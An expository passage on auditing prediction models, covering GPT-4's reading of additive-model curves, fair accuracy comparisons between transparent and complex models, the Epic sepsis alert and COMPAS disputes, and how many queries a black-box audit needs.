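Reading dozens of curves is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. Lengerich and colleagues convert each curve into a list of intervals and values, ask GPT-4 to describe it and note anything surprising, then combine the notes. The pneumonia model is 43,592 tokens long when written as text, which was too long for GPT-4 to process at once in 2023, but no single curve is longer than 2,345 tokens.

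In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) measured how well this works on 31 curves. For the test of direction, they also turned the curves upside down.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read a value from a curve | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognise a curve that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

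GPT-4 also wrongly classified 9 of 50 curves as monotone. Most of these were nearly monotone, but an auditor may be looking for small reversals. Its answers did seem to be based on the curves rather than on prior knowledge. When the researchers swapped "male" and "female" in a model of survival on the Titanic, GPT-4 described being male as raising the chance of survival and flagged this as counterintuitive.

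Reading a curve correctly doesn't guarantee a correct answer about a patient. When asked about an 82-year-old with pneumonia, GPT-4 read the value 0.29 from the age curve and converted it to a 57.2% risk of death. Lengerich and colleagues call this answer correct, but it leaves out the model's constant, −2.1. Adding the constant gives log-odds of −1.81, or a risk of about 14%.

GPT-4 listed six inputs as the most surprising in the pneumonia model: heart rate, systolic blood pressure, albumin, creatinine, sodium and the percentage of immature white cells known as bands. Some of these flags are useful. For example, the albumin axis included impossible negative values. But the blood-pressure flag looks like a false alarm. GPT-4 described as surprising the fall in risk as blood pressure rises, but very low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in hospital patients, as a footnote in the same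 paper mentions. The list also omits asthma, the most famous problem in these data. GPT-3.5 did much worse in another test, inventing five "surprises" when the researchers gave it no model.

These studies didn't test whether the flagged effects were false. One clinician judged GPT-4's comment on creatinine accurate and potentially useful, and Bordt and colleagues treat such comments as hypotheses for experts to verify. A newer experiment suggests that few would be confirmed. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra examine stroke models by querying them, without seeing any curves. It listed 601 unexpected relationships in eight models without planted flaws, including two EBMs. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs. Some of the others may be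 real but too weak to detect in about 7,600 patients.

It also reported an average of 22.5 problems per run on the EBMs, compared with 1.5 on logistic regressions. Most of the problems reported across all the models were steps, many of them real but small. EBMs consist of steps, so a reader who objects to every step will list many problems.

A pattern can pass a test on later patients and still be one the model shouldn't use. The asthma pattern would probably have passed, because later patients with asthma would also have gone to intensive care. An auditor needs to ask separately whether a pattern is real in the data and whether it would still hold once people act on the model's predictions.

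### Where reading fails

Correlated inputs can make individual curves misleading. In one synthetic experiment in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025), an input and its mirror image share an effect, so either curve alone understates it. In another, two inputs differ only by noise of 0.1 in either direction, and their curves are nearly opposite. Suppose the curves are 5x and −5z. A patient with x = 2 and z = 2.1 gets +10 from one and −10.5 from the other, for a total of −0.5. Someone who read either curve alone would think its input dominated the prediction. Auditors should plot correlated inputs together and add up their contributions for real patients.

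Pair terms can reverse what the single curves seem to show. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) gives the example min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂. Both single curves slope downwards, but raising both inputs from 1 to 2 raises the output from 0.8 to 1.6. An EBM is less likely to produce such an extreme case because it learns the single curves first. Still, the most influential term in the earthquake model was the pair of elevation and shaking strength, which moved the log-odds by 0.78 on average. That model has five curves and ten pair grids of 900 cells each, so an auditor who read only the curves would miss much of what it does.

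An additive model can be too large to read in full even without many pairwise terms. Caruana and colleagues also trained one to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms. At one minute per term, reading it would take about 74 hours. The researchers explained the predictions for three patients by listing the six terms that added most to each patient's predicted risk. These lists help a doctor with a particular patient, but they leave thousands of other terms unchecked.

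People can also explain away an odd curve that they have read correctly. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to examine a loan model that gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than those with a little more. Five said this made sense, because people without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five changed the curve anyway, one to avoid penalizing people for having no debt. The explanation may be true, but it was a guess. Caruana and colleagues similarly suggest that the jump in pneumonia risk at 67 might reflect retirement, and the one at 86 a change in how doctors treat very old patients.

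An auditor can avoid accepting such stories too easily by writing down which direction they expect each curve to take before looking at it, and by asking what else would be true if the story were right. Caruana and colleagues propose training on another sample to see whether the jump at 86 persists. If retirement explains the jump at 67, the jump should be smaller among people who were still working at that age.

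## Checking whether a transparent model predicts as well

The pneumonia researchers chose logistic regression over more accurate neural networks because they wanted a model they could inspect. Other hospitals need to know how much accuracy they would lose by doing the same. If a transparent model predicts as well, there is little reason to use one that is harder to audit. An auditor can find out whether it does by training a transparent model for the same task, or by checking a comparison the developer has already made.

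### Making the comparison fair

A fair comparison has seven steps:

1. Give every model the same cases and inputs, divided into the same training, validation and test sets.
2. Tune every model with similar effort, without using the test set.
3. Remove leaked inputs, which reveal the outcome in a way they couldn't when the model is in use.
4. Decide in advance how much accuracy would be too much to lose.
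5. Compare the models on the same test cases with a paired test.
6. Check calibration, which means checking, for example, that about 10 in 100 people with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome.
7. Apply the finished models, unchanged, to later data.

Many published comparisons fail the first two steps. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) examined 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning for clinical predictions. In 48 of them, the testing was unclear or possibly biased, often because researchers had tuned a model or selected its inputs using all the data, including the test cases. The review also checked whether the studies treated both kinds of model equally. A comparison is unfair, for instance, if a random forest gets each patient's exact age and logistic regression gets only "over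 65".

The fourth step is needed because "no significant difference" is weak evidence that two models are equally good. A test on 200 patients could easily miss a large loss in performance. In a non-inferiority test, researchers first set a margin, such as 0.005 of AUROC, and the transparent model passes only if the data rule out a loss that large. With a loss of 0.005, the model ranks five more of every 1,000 pairs of patients wrongly.

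Pairing, or testing both models on the same people, makes such a small margin testable. Suppose each model's AUROC has a standard error of 0.004. If researchers tested the models on different people, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.0057, which is larger than the margin. Pairing reduces this error because an unusual test set raises or lowers both scores together. If the scores have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.0013.

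Testing on new data matters because a more detailed model can predict better on the data used to build it but no better elsewhere. In *Clinical-learning versus machine-learning for transdiagnostic prediction of psychosis onset in individuals at-risk*, Fusar-Poli, Stringer and colleagues (2019) replaced broad groups of diagnoses in a risk model with hundreds of specific ones. The model's C-index, a version of AUROC for outcomes that occur over time, rose from 0.800 to 0.833 on the original patients. On patients from other parts of London, the two versions predicted about equally well.

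### Ten models and two leaked inputs

Many researchers have used a US telephone survey, the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, to train models that identify people who have had a heart attack. The models' AUROCs cluster around 0.89. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, investigated where that accuracy comes from. They used the 2022 survey answers of 442,067 people, of whom 25,108 (5.7%) reported a past heart attack.

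Two of the 39 inputs leak information about the outcome: a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and a chest CT scan. Doctors often make that diagnosis or order a scan because of a heart attack, so a model that uses these inputs is partly predicting the attack from its consequences.

The researchers trained ten models with and without the leaked inputs, on five random splits of the data. They tuned most of the models, but not TabPFN and TabICL. These two are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained to handle tables in general, so they need only labelled examples of the new task. For the last column, the researchers applied the 2022 models to 430,755 people surveyed in 2023, using 34 inputs that both surveys included.

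| Model | AUROC, all 39 inputs | Without the two leaked inputs | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8378 |
| Logistic regression with curves | 0.8912 | 0.8407 | 0.8375 |
| Random forest | 0.8907 | 0.8407 | 0.8373 |
| Additive model (EBM) | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8395 |
| XGBoost | 0.8930 | 0.8430 | 0.8400 |
| LightGBM | 0.8925 | 0.8428 | 0.8399 |
| CatBoost | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8410 |
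| Neural network | 0.8927 | 0.8432 | 0.8401 |
| TabPFN | 0.8905 | 0.8395 | 0.8373 |
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8411 |

Removing the two leaked inputs lowered every model's score by about 0.05, ten times the 0.005 margin that the researchers had set in advance. The additive model passed the non-inferiority test against all nine others, with and without those inputs. TabPFN scored 0.0042 lower than the additive model, but the researchers believe this was only because they gave TabPFN samples of 10,000 people at a time instead of the full training set.

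This result reflects the survey more than it reflects additive models. Without the leaked inputs, all ten models fall within 0.0045 of one another, so almost any of them could have passed against any other. Even plain logistic regression came within 0.0035 of the best model. The leaked inputs had inflated every score and made the spread slightly narrower, at 0.0028, although the paper says that removing them collapsed the models into a narrow band.

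Differences this small can still affect a lot of people. At the thresholds chosen in 2022, the additive model correctly identified 65.6% of people in the 2023 survey who had not had a heart attack, and CatBoost identified 66.1%. The additive model therefore raised about 2,000 more false alarms among these 407,000 people, but it also found roughly 20 more of the 23,000 who had had a heart attack. A health service would have to decide whether easier auditing justifies the extra appointments.

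Calibration differed much more than AUROC, because of a training setting rather than the type of model. Few people had had a heart attack, so the researchers weighted each of them about 16.6 times as heavily as a person without one when training most of the models. This multiplies the predicted odds by about 16.6, so a person with a true risk of 5.7% gets a prediction of about 50%. The weighting barely changes the ranking, so the error does not show up in AUROC. When the researchers retrained the additive model and CatBoost without the weighting, both were well calibrated.

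The additive model was also far faster, scoring 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took 1,154 seconds. At those rates, an auditor who wants to try a million invented cases would wait about a second for the additive model and more than three and a half hours for TabICL.

All ten models identify past heart attacks rather than predict future ones. Everyone answered the survey after any attack had happened, so even the remaining inputs may partly be consequences of it. For example, someone may have stopped smoking or rated their health as poor because of a heart attack. Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge that some inputs, such as the date of the last check-up, may still reflect the care people received. The comparison between the models is fair because all ten had the same inputs, but it may not hold for people who haven't yet had an attack.

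### Repairing the gap between women and men

The researchers also tested whether a transparent model is easier to make fair. With one threshold for everyone, the additive model detected 75.4% of women's past heart attacks and 89.0% of men's. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points over the five splits, almost the same as XGBoost's 12.7.

They first edited the additive model's terms for sex, including its pair terms. Halving these terms cut the gap to 0.041, but removing them completely left it at 0.043. The paper concludes that other inputs act as stand-ins for sex. A reversal of the gap seems a more likely explanation for most of this pattern. Halving the terms lowered the gap by 0.087, so removing the rest should have taken it to about −0.046, with women detected more often than men. If the paper reports only the gap's size, that would be close to the 0.043 it gives. The gap in false alarms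 also fell and then rose, from 0.141 to 0.042 to 0.064. An auditor should ask for the figures with their signs, because the two explanations require different repairs.

The researchers then added a separate constant for each sex, which reduced the gap to 0.010. This is equivalent to using a separate threshold for each sex. For example, if the threshold is 50%, adding 0.3 to every woman's log-odds flags exactly the women whose original prediction was above about 43%. Setting separate thresholds without editing the model gave a gap of 0.013 for the additive model and 0.011 for XGBoost. The differences between these three results are within the noise.

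So the repair didn't require a transparent model. Editing leaves a record of exactly which terms changed, which helps a later auditor, but a pair of thresholds is easy to record too. Both methods also had the same side effect. Heart attacks are less common among women, so making women easier to flag meant that a smaller share of those flagged had really had one. The gap between the sexes in that share grew from 0.038 to 0.070.

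### Checking SHAP and LIME against known answers

An additive model shows exactly how much each input contributes, so researchers can use it to check post hoc explanation methods. Bin Tareaf and colleagues ranked the inputs by their exact importance and compared this ranking with those from SHAP and LIME. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of inputs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

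A version of SHAP that needs only query access scored 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500. The higher score means it ordered about 93% of pairs correctly. LIME's score levelled off at about 0.63, or 81% of pairs, as samples increased. The paper says LIME misidentified roughly half of the ten strongest inputs, but the overlap it reports implies about four. That overlap, 0.45, is the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on either.

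Some of the disagreement may come from differing definitions, since an EBM lists a pair term separately while SHAP divides it between the two inputs. The researchers also applied SHAP to XGBoost and got 0.884, but this is little evidence about SHAP's accuracy, because XGBoost may rely on different inputs from the additive model. The tests on the additive model itself are more informative, and they suggest that an auditor can use SHAP, with enough samples, to find a model's main inputs, but shouldn't rely on LIME for an overall ranking.

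### Other comparisons

Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies containing 282 usable comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning. In the 137 comparisons with a high risk of bias, machine learning's AUROC was higher by an average of 0.34 on the log-odds scale, roughly the difference between 0.75 and 0.81. In the 145 with a low risk of bias, the average difference was zero.

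The estimate is too imprecise to strongly support simple models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.18, so if logistic regression scored 0.75, machine learning might typically score anywhere between 0.71 and 0.78. The heart-attack study's margin was far stricter. The review also counted single decision trees, which are transparent, as machine learning, so it didn't compare transparent models with black-box ones. Those trees did worse than the other learned methods. Most of the studies were small, with a median of 1,250 patients.

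Later reviews haven't overturned the result. *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Major Cardiovascular Events*, which covers patients who have had a heart attack, reports a C-index of 0.76 for complex models on validation data and 0.80 for logistic regression. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, on stroke treatment, reports an average AUROC of 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning, whose results ranged from 0.65 to 0.98. Both reviews pool studies of different patients, so they are weaker evidence than studies that test the models on the same patients.

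A complex model can help to build a simple one. In *Temporal Generalizability of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Postoperative Delirium*, a logistic regression with eight inputs ranked patients about as well as machine learning models that used all the available data, and it was better calibrated than XGBoost. The researchers chose the eight inputs from those that XGBoost and a penalised regression had ranked highest. An auditor who builds a transparent model for comparison can choose its inputs the same way, provided that the test cases are not used in the selection.

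Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, argue that regression tends to suit clinical data because the data are noisy, have few inputs and cover a modest number of patients. They cite a study in which random forests could need more than 20 times as many outcome events per input as logistic regression. But a large dataset doesn't guarantee an advantage for complex models, as the survey of 442,067 people shows.

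The choice among transparent models can affect accuracy as much as the choice between a transparent model and a complex one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares nine transparent methods on 137 number-prediction tasks and seven on 79 yes-or-no tasks. EBMs ranked first at predicting numbers, and ordinary linear models ranked near the bottom. On yes-or-no tasks, EBMs had a slight lead, and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. The benchmark includes no black-box models, so it can't show whether transparency reduces accuracy, but it does show that testing only a linear model isn't enough to judge how well transparent models predict.

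### Where transparency costs accuracy

Complex models do predict better on some tables of data. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compared models on seven public datasets using macro F1. The F1 score for a category combines the share of the model's guesses for that category that are right with the share of the category's true cases that the model finds. Macro F1 is the simple average of these scores, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

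| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |
| Car | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| Churn | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Spambase | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| Adult | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |

Logistic regression predicts very poorly on Covertype, where the task is to identify the type of forest on a patch of land. Most of its shortfall comes from its straight-line form, since a decision tree makes up about four-fifths of the difference. But the tree may not be readable, because fitting 581,012 cases well could take thousands of leaves. Elhadri and colleagues didn't test an additive model, so we don't know how much predictive performance a transparent model would lose on these datasets. The loss is probably large on Gesture, because even the tree scored 0.19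 lower than XGBoost.

The paper's own model, XNNTab, scored 0.878 on Covertype and 0.634 on Gesture. It is a neural network whose final step adds up learned features, which are labelled with short if-then rules. The paper overstates the model's transparency by calling it fully interpretable, because the rules describe only some of the cases that strongly activate a feature, some features get no rule, and a Covertype prediction uses 115 features on average.

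Transparent models can also predict less well on medical data. The refitted fall score reached 0.91, while XGBoost reached 0.94, a gap six times the margin in the heart-attack study.

### Rudin's argument and the Rashomon set

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is about structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age or the number of past arrests. She reports that the three-rule CORELS list predicts arrests about as accurately as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. This is a good argument against paying for a secret formula, but it doesn't test whether simple models predict as well as complex ones. She says that people designed COMPAS by hand, and that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

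Cynthia Rudin's team tried to predict fires and explosions in manholes on New York's electricity grid. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Because engineers could read the simpler models, they noticed errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did. A comparison on a fixed dataset doesn't measure this benefit.

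She also has a mathematical argument for why accurate transparent models should be common. It starts from what the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the set of these models as

R = { f in F such that L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

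Here F is the class of models being considered, L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f* is the best model and ε is a tolerance. If the best model gets 20% of cases wrong and ε is one percentage point, every model in F that gets at most 21% wrong is in the Rashomon set.

The argument requires that the set of good models is large and that every complex model has a simple one close to it. The models can be pictured as points on a map, with the few simple ones marked as towns. If nowhere is more than 10 km from a town, every circle with a radius of 10 km contains one. A region of good models with room for four separate circles must therefore contain at least four simple models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) states the general version, that there are at least as many simple models as circles that fit.

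Noise helps make the Rashomon set large. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains that noisy outcomes make complex models generalise worse, which pushes people towards simpler classes in which more of the models perform alike. Noise also narrows the gap between models' error rates. Suppose one model is wrong in 2% of cases and another in 8%. If chance then reverses 30% of the outcomes, their error rates become 30.8% and 33.2%, so the gap shrinks from 6 points to 2.4. With a tolerance of 3 points, the second model now belongs to the Rashomon set.

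The set is difficult to measure directly, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a quick rule of thumb from Semenova and colleagues. If several very different kinds of model all perform similarly on a dataset, the set is probably large. The heart-attack survey easily meets this condition, but Covertype does not.

### Gaps in the argument

A model can be simple in the mathematical sense and still be unreadable. Rudin gives the example of replacing a polynomial with one of lower degree. With 40 inputs, a polynomial of degree five can have more than 1.2 million terms, too many for anyone to read, even though it is simpler than one of degree ten. The argument therefore supports small trees and additive models only when they can closely imitate the better complex models.

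Proving that a good simple model exists doesn't tell you how to find it. *Can we Agree?* notes that computing the Rashomon set is NP-hard, and *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) says that finding an optimal simple model can be harder than proving that one exists. These are worst cases, though, and Rudin reports that programs can now list all the good sparse trees for some datasets.

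Breiman drew the opposite conclusion in 2001, writing that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". Rudin replies that Breiman was comparing complex models with linear ones and with trees from CART, a greedy program from 1984. Her reply is convincing for many of the clinical datasets, where additive models match boosted trees, but it doesn't settle cases like Gesture.

Skeptric's blog post *Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin* (2020) argues that most of the evidence Rudin cites is her own and that the complex models in it may have been weak. It also says that interpretable models don't generally appear among the winners of machine learning competitions. The first objection is reasonable, though independent comparisons such as the heart-attack study have since weakened it. Competition results matter less to a hospital, because tiny gains can decide them. Rudin makes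 a similar complaint about researchers on the other side, who she says tune their own new methods carefully and the older ones poorly.

Rudin says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, as long as each field can define interpretability for itself. That definition is so flexible that it's hard to say what would prove her wrong. An auditor should ask whether a particular transparent model can answer the audit's questions, and then measure how much accuracy it loses.

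A large Rashomon set also complicates auditing, because two models with the same AUROC can rely on different inputs and give the same patient very different risks. A curve shows what one model does, but an equally accurate model might have a different curve. Rudin sees this as an advantage, since experts can choose the version that makes most sense to them. Developers also can't defend a questionable rule just by saying that the data required it, because an auditor can ask them to look for an equally accurate model without the rule.

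Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce black-box models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. For tabular data, this usually takes little extra work, because the developer has already prepared the data and can train an EBM on it.

### Images, sound and text

Rudin's claim is weakest for data whose individual inputs have no fixed meaning. A mole may appear anywhere in a photograph of skin, so the brightness of a given pixel can be a sign of disease in one picture and irrelevant in the next. An additive model would have to use the same curve for that pixel in every photograph. Similarly, starting the recording of a cough a tenth of a second later changes nearly every measurement, though the cough is the same.

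Text has the same difficulty. "Chest pain but no fever" and "fever but no chest pain" contain the same words, so an additive model that counts words must treat them as identical. A neural network can use word order to distinguish them.

Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate image and language tasks, and attributes this to the lack of noise in those tasks. If a picture contains a chair, the right label is always "chair", so many models are less likely to perform equally well. Low noise can't be the whole reason, because simple models also fall short on noisy image tasks. Predicting from a chest X-ray whether a patient will die within five years is very noisy, and many networks might do it equally well. But small trees and additive models built directly on pixels would still predict far less accurately than any of those networks, so the second condition of the argument fails.

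Developers can partly get around this by having a network extract meaningful features, such as the width of a mole, and passing them to a transparent model. The auditor can then read how the features produce the prediction, but not how the network measured them. If the network mistakes surgical ink for part of the mole, the prediction can be wrong even though every later step is readable.

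## Auditing a model that can only be queried

When an owner keeps a model secret, an auditor has to work from its outputs, however simple the model is. Auditors have had to do this with a sepsis alert used in many US hospitals and with COMPAS, a score that predicts arrests. In both cases, having the formula would have let them answer some questions quickly, but not others.

### The Epic sepsis alert

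Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and prompt treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, sells a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Version 1, released in 2018, is a logistic regression trained with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. An auditor with the weights could read it much like the heart-risk regression for the 60-year-old smoker, but Epic hadn't published them.

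Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) independently tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model that hundreds of hospitals were already using. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, they compared its scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6 points, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Only 183 of the flagged stays were sepsis cases in which the patient had not received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

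Epic's own documents gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The company replied that the hospital had chosen a low threshold and that the study didn't account for the tuning a hospital should do first. A higher threshold would cut false alarms, but the choice of threshold doesn't affect the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Administrators at customer hospitals can see the model's full formula and inputs, so Epic also denied that the model was secret, but it was closed to the public and to researchers elsewhere.

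Anyone who read the formula could have spotted a likely fault in its use of antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect sepsis, so the model was partly predicting a diagnosis from the response to it. Models of past heart attacks had the same problem when they used chest scans. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at the same hospital.

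| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Scores before the first sign that staff were testing for or treating sepsis | 0.47 |

The last figure is slightly worse than guessing. Part of the drop may be due to the model having less information, since staff had placed far fewer orders by that point. An auditor with the formula would have known where to look, but measuring the problem required patient records.

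Another fault was in how Epic defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the 2021 study, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. Singh doesn't think Epic's calculations were wrong, only that it defined sepsis poorly. As with the refitted fall score, an auditor can't tell from the weights how the developer defined the label and has to find that out separately.

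### Version 2 and the choice of measure

In 2022 Epic released version 2, which uses boosted trees. These would be much harder for an auditor to read than version 1's weights, but researchers tested both versions the same way, by comparing scores with outcomes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the two versions side by side on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Version 2 did better at all four, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against version 1's 0.65 to 0.84.

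*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 elsewhere.

| Study | Trained or tuned on local patients? | What the AUROC measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | Yes | One score per visit | 0.82 to 0.92 |
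| Wong and colleagues (2026) | Yes | Every score, for sepsis in the next 12 hours | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | One score per visit, under three definitions of sepsis | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | Every score, for sepsis in the next 8 hours | 0.84 to 0.86, for two of the definitions |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | One score per visit | 0.86 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | Scores at each hour of the stay, for sepsis in the next 8 hours | 0.62 |

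The figures of 0.86 and 0.62 are for the same model and the same patients, but the researchers calculated them differently. For the higher figure, they took each patient's highest score, using only the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it and the whole stay for everyone else. Half of the stays without sepsis lasted less than about five hours, so those patients had few chances to get a high score. For the lower figure, the researchers compared patients at the same hour of their stay. The other two studies probably got higher results for individual scores partly because they pooled all hours. Most sepsis begins soon after arrival, so pooling improves the result of a model that gives higher scores early on. Local training may also have helped.

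The number of false alarms also depends on whether auditors judge whole visits or each score. At Epic's suggested threshold of 25, Tuttle and colleagues counted about six false alerts for every true one by visit, and 24 by score.

Results also vary between hospitals. Version 1 did worse where sepsis and serious illness were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. With version 2, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. An auditor has to say exactly which patients and which measure a result covers, whether or not they can read the model's trees.

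### COMPAS

Outsiders have argued about COMPAS since 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with later criminal records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported that 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had a medium or high score, against 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race.

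Both statements can be true. Suppose police later arrest 500 of 1,000 people in one group and 300 of 1,000 in another. In each group, the score flags 60% of the people who are later arrested, and 60% of its flags are correct. It flags 500 people in the first group, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40% of those who are not arrested. It flags 300 people in the second group, 120 of them wrongly, which is 17% of those who are not arrested. Publishing the formula wouldn't settle the disagreement, which is about which comparison to judge the score by.

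A second dispute was about the formula. ProPublica fitted its own regression to the scores and found that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants of similar age and criminal record. Rudin argues that this analysis misjudged how COMPAS uses age. If the score falls steeply through the early twenties, a regression that assumes a simpler relationship can wrongly attribute some of the effect of age to race. Outsiders can only argue about which approximation fits better, but anyone with the formula could look up the age term and recalculate a defendant's score to find typing errors in the inputs, which Rudin says are common.

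The rule list that Rudin compares with COMPAS can be audited by reading its rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. But even if the list and COMPAS are about equally accurate, they may disagree about many defendants, so auditing the list doesn't show how COMPAS treated any of them.

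### Estimating a gap from queries

The sepsis and COMPAS researchers used old records. An auditor with query access can also choose the inputs. Take a lender whose model approves or rejects loan applications, and an auditor who wants to know whether it approves men and women at the same rate. The audit has four steps:

1. Choose the quantity, here the difference between the two approval rates, and the population it applies to.
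2. Draw a random sample of n women and n men from that population and submit their applications.
3. Subtract one approval rate from the other.
4. State the margin of error.

If the true approval rates are p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

The margin is widest when both approval rates are 50%, where it equals 1.96 × √(0.5/n). For a margin of 0.02, the auditor therefore needs n = 0.5 × (1.96/0.02)² = 4,802 queries per group, or 9,604 in total. Halving the margin takes four times as many queries. If both rates are about 10%, about 1,730 queries per group are enough for a margin of 0.02. With only 100 per group, the margin can be as wide as 0.14, so the auditor could easily miss a gap of ten percentage points.

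This formula doesn't depend on the type of model, so the same 4,802 queries work for a point score and for a neural network with a billion weights. Auditing a complicated model for gaps between groups is therefore no harder than auditing a simple one, as long as the owner answers honestly and doesn't change the model.

An auditor who knows the form of a model's equation, as with the Framingham score, can still recover its weights with a few well-chosen queries. If the owner discloses that the model is an additive score with 18 yes-or-no items, and each query returns the exact score, 19 queries are enough. The auditor can then calculate the score for everyone in the population and find the gap with no sampling error.

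Random queries are much worse at finding rare behaviour. If a backdoor affects one ordinary application in 10,000, a sample of 9,604 queries has about a 62% chance of including such a case, and the auditor needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance. Even if the sample includes one, the auditor may not notice a single wrongly approved loan among thousands of decisions.

### When the owner can change the model

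The owner may also behave well only during the audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a game. The owner first declares a class of models, such as decision trees of a certain depth, and uses one of them. The auditor sends queries, and may base each one on earlier answers. The owner answers truthfully. After the audit, the owner may switch to any other model in the class that gives the same answers to those queries. The answers must stay the same because the auditor could repeat the queries and notice a change.

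The auditor wants to know how much the approval gap could change after the switch. The paper measures this by the diameter, which is the largest difference in the gap between any two models in the class that fit the recorded answers. The gap ranges from −1, where the model approves all men and no women, to +1, where it approves all women and no men, so the diameter is at most 2.

Suppose the class contains every possible function. There are 1,000 possible applicants, 500 women and 500 men, and the auditor queries 100 of each. In this class, the answer for one applicant reveals nothing about the answer for another. After the audit, the owner can approve all 400 remaining women and none of the remaining men, which adds 0.8 to the gap, or do the opposite, which subtracts 0.8. The diameter is 1.6. In general it is

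diameter = 2 − (share of women queried + share of men queried)

Only the number of queries in each group matters, not which applicants the auditor picked, so a clever strategy can't beat a random sample that takes as many applicants from each group. To get the diameter down to 0.04, the width of a margin of ±0.02, the auditor would have to query 98% of all possible applicants. The 4,802 queries are still enough to measure the gap in the model running during the audit, but the theorem is about what the owner could run afterwards.

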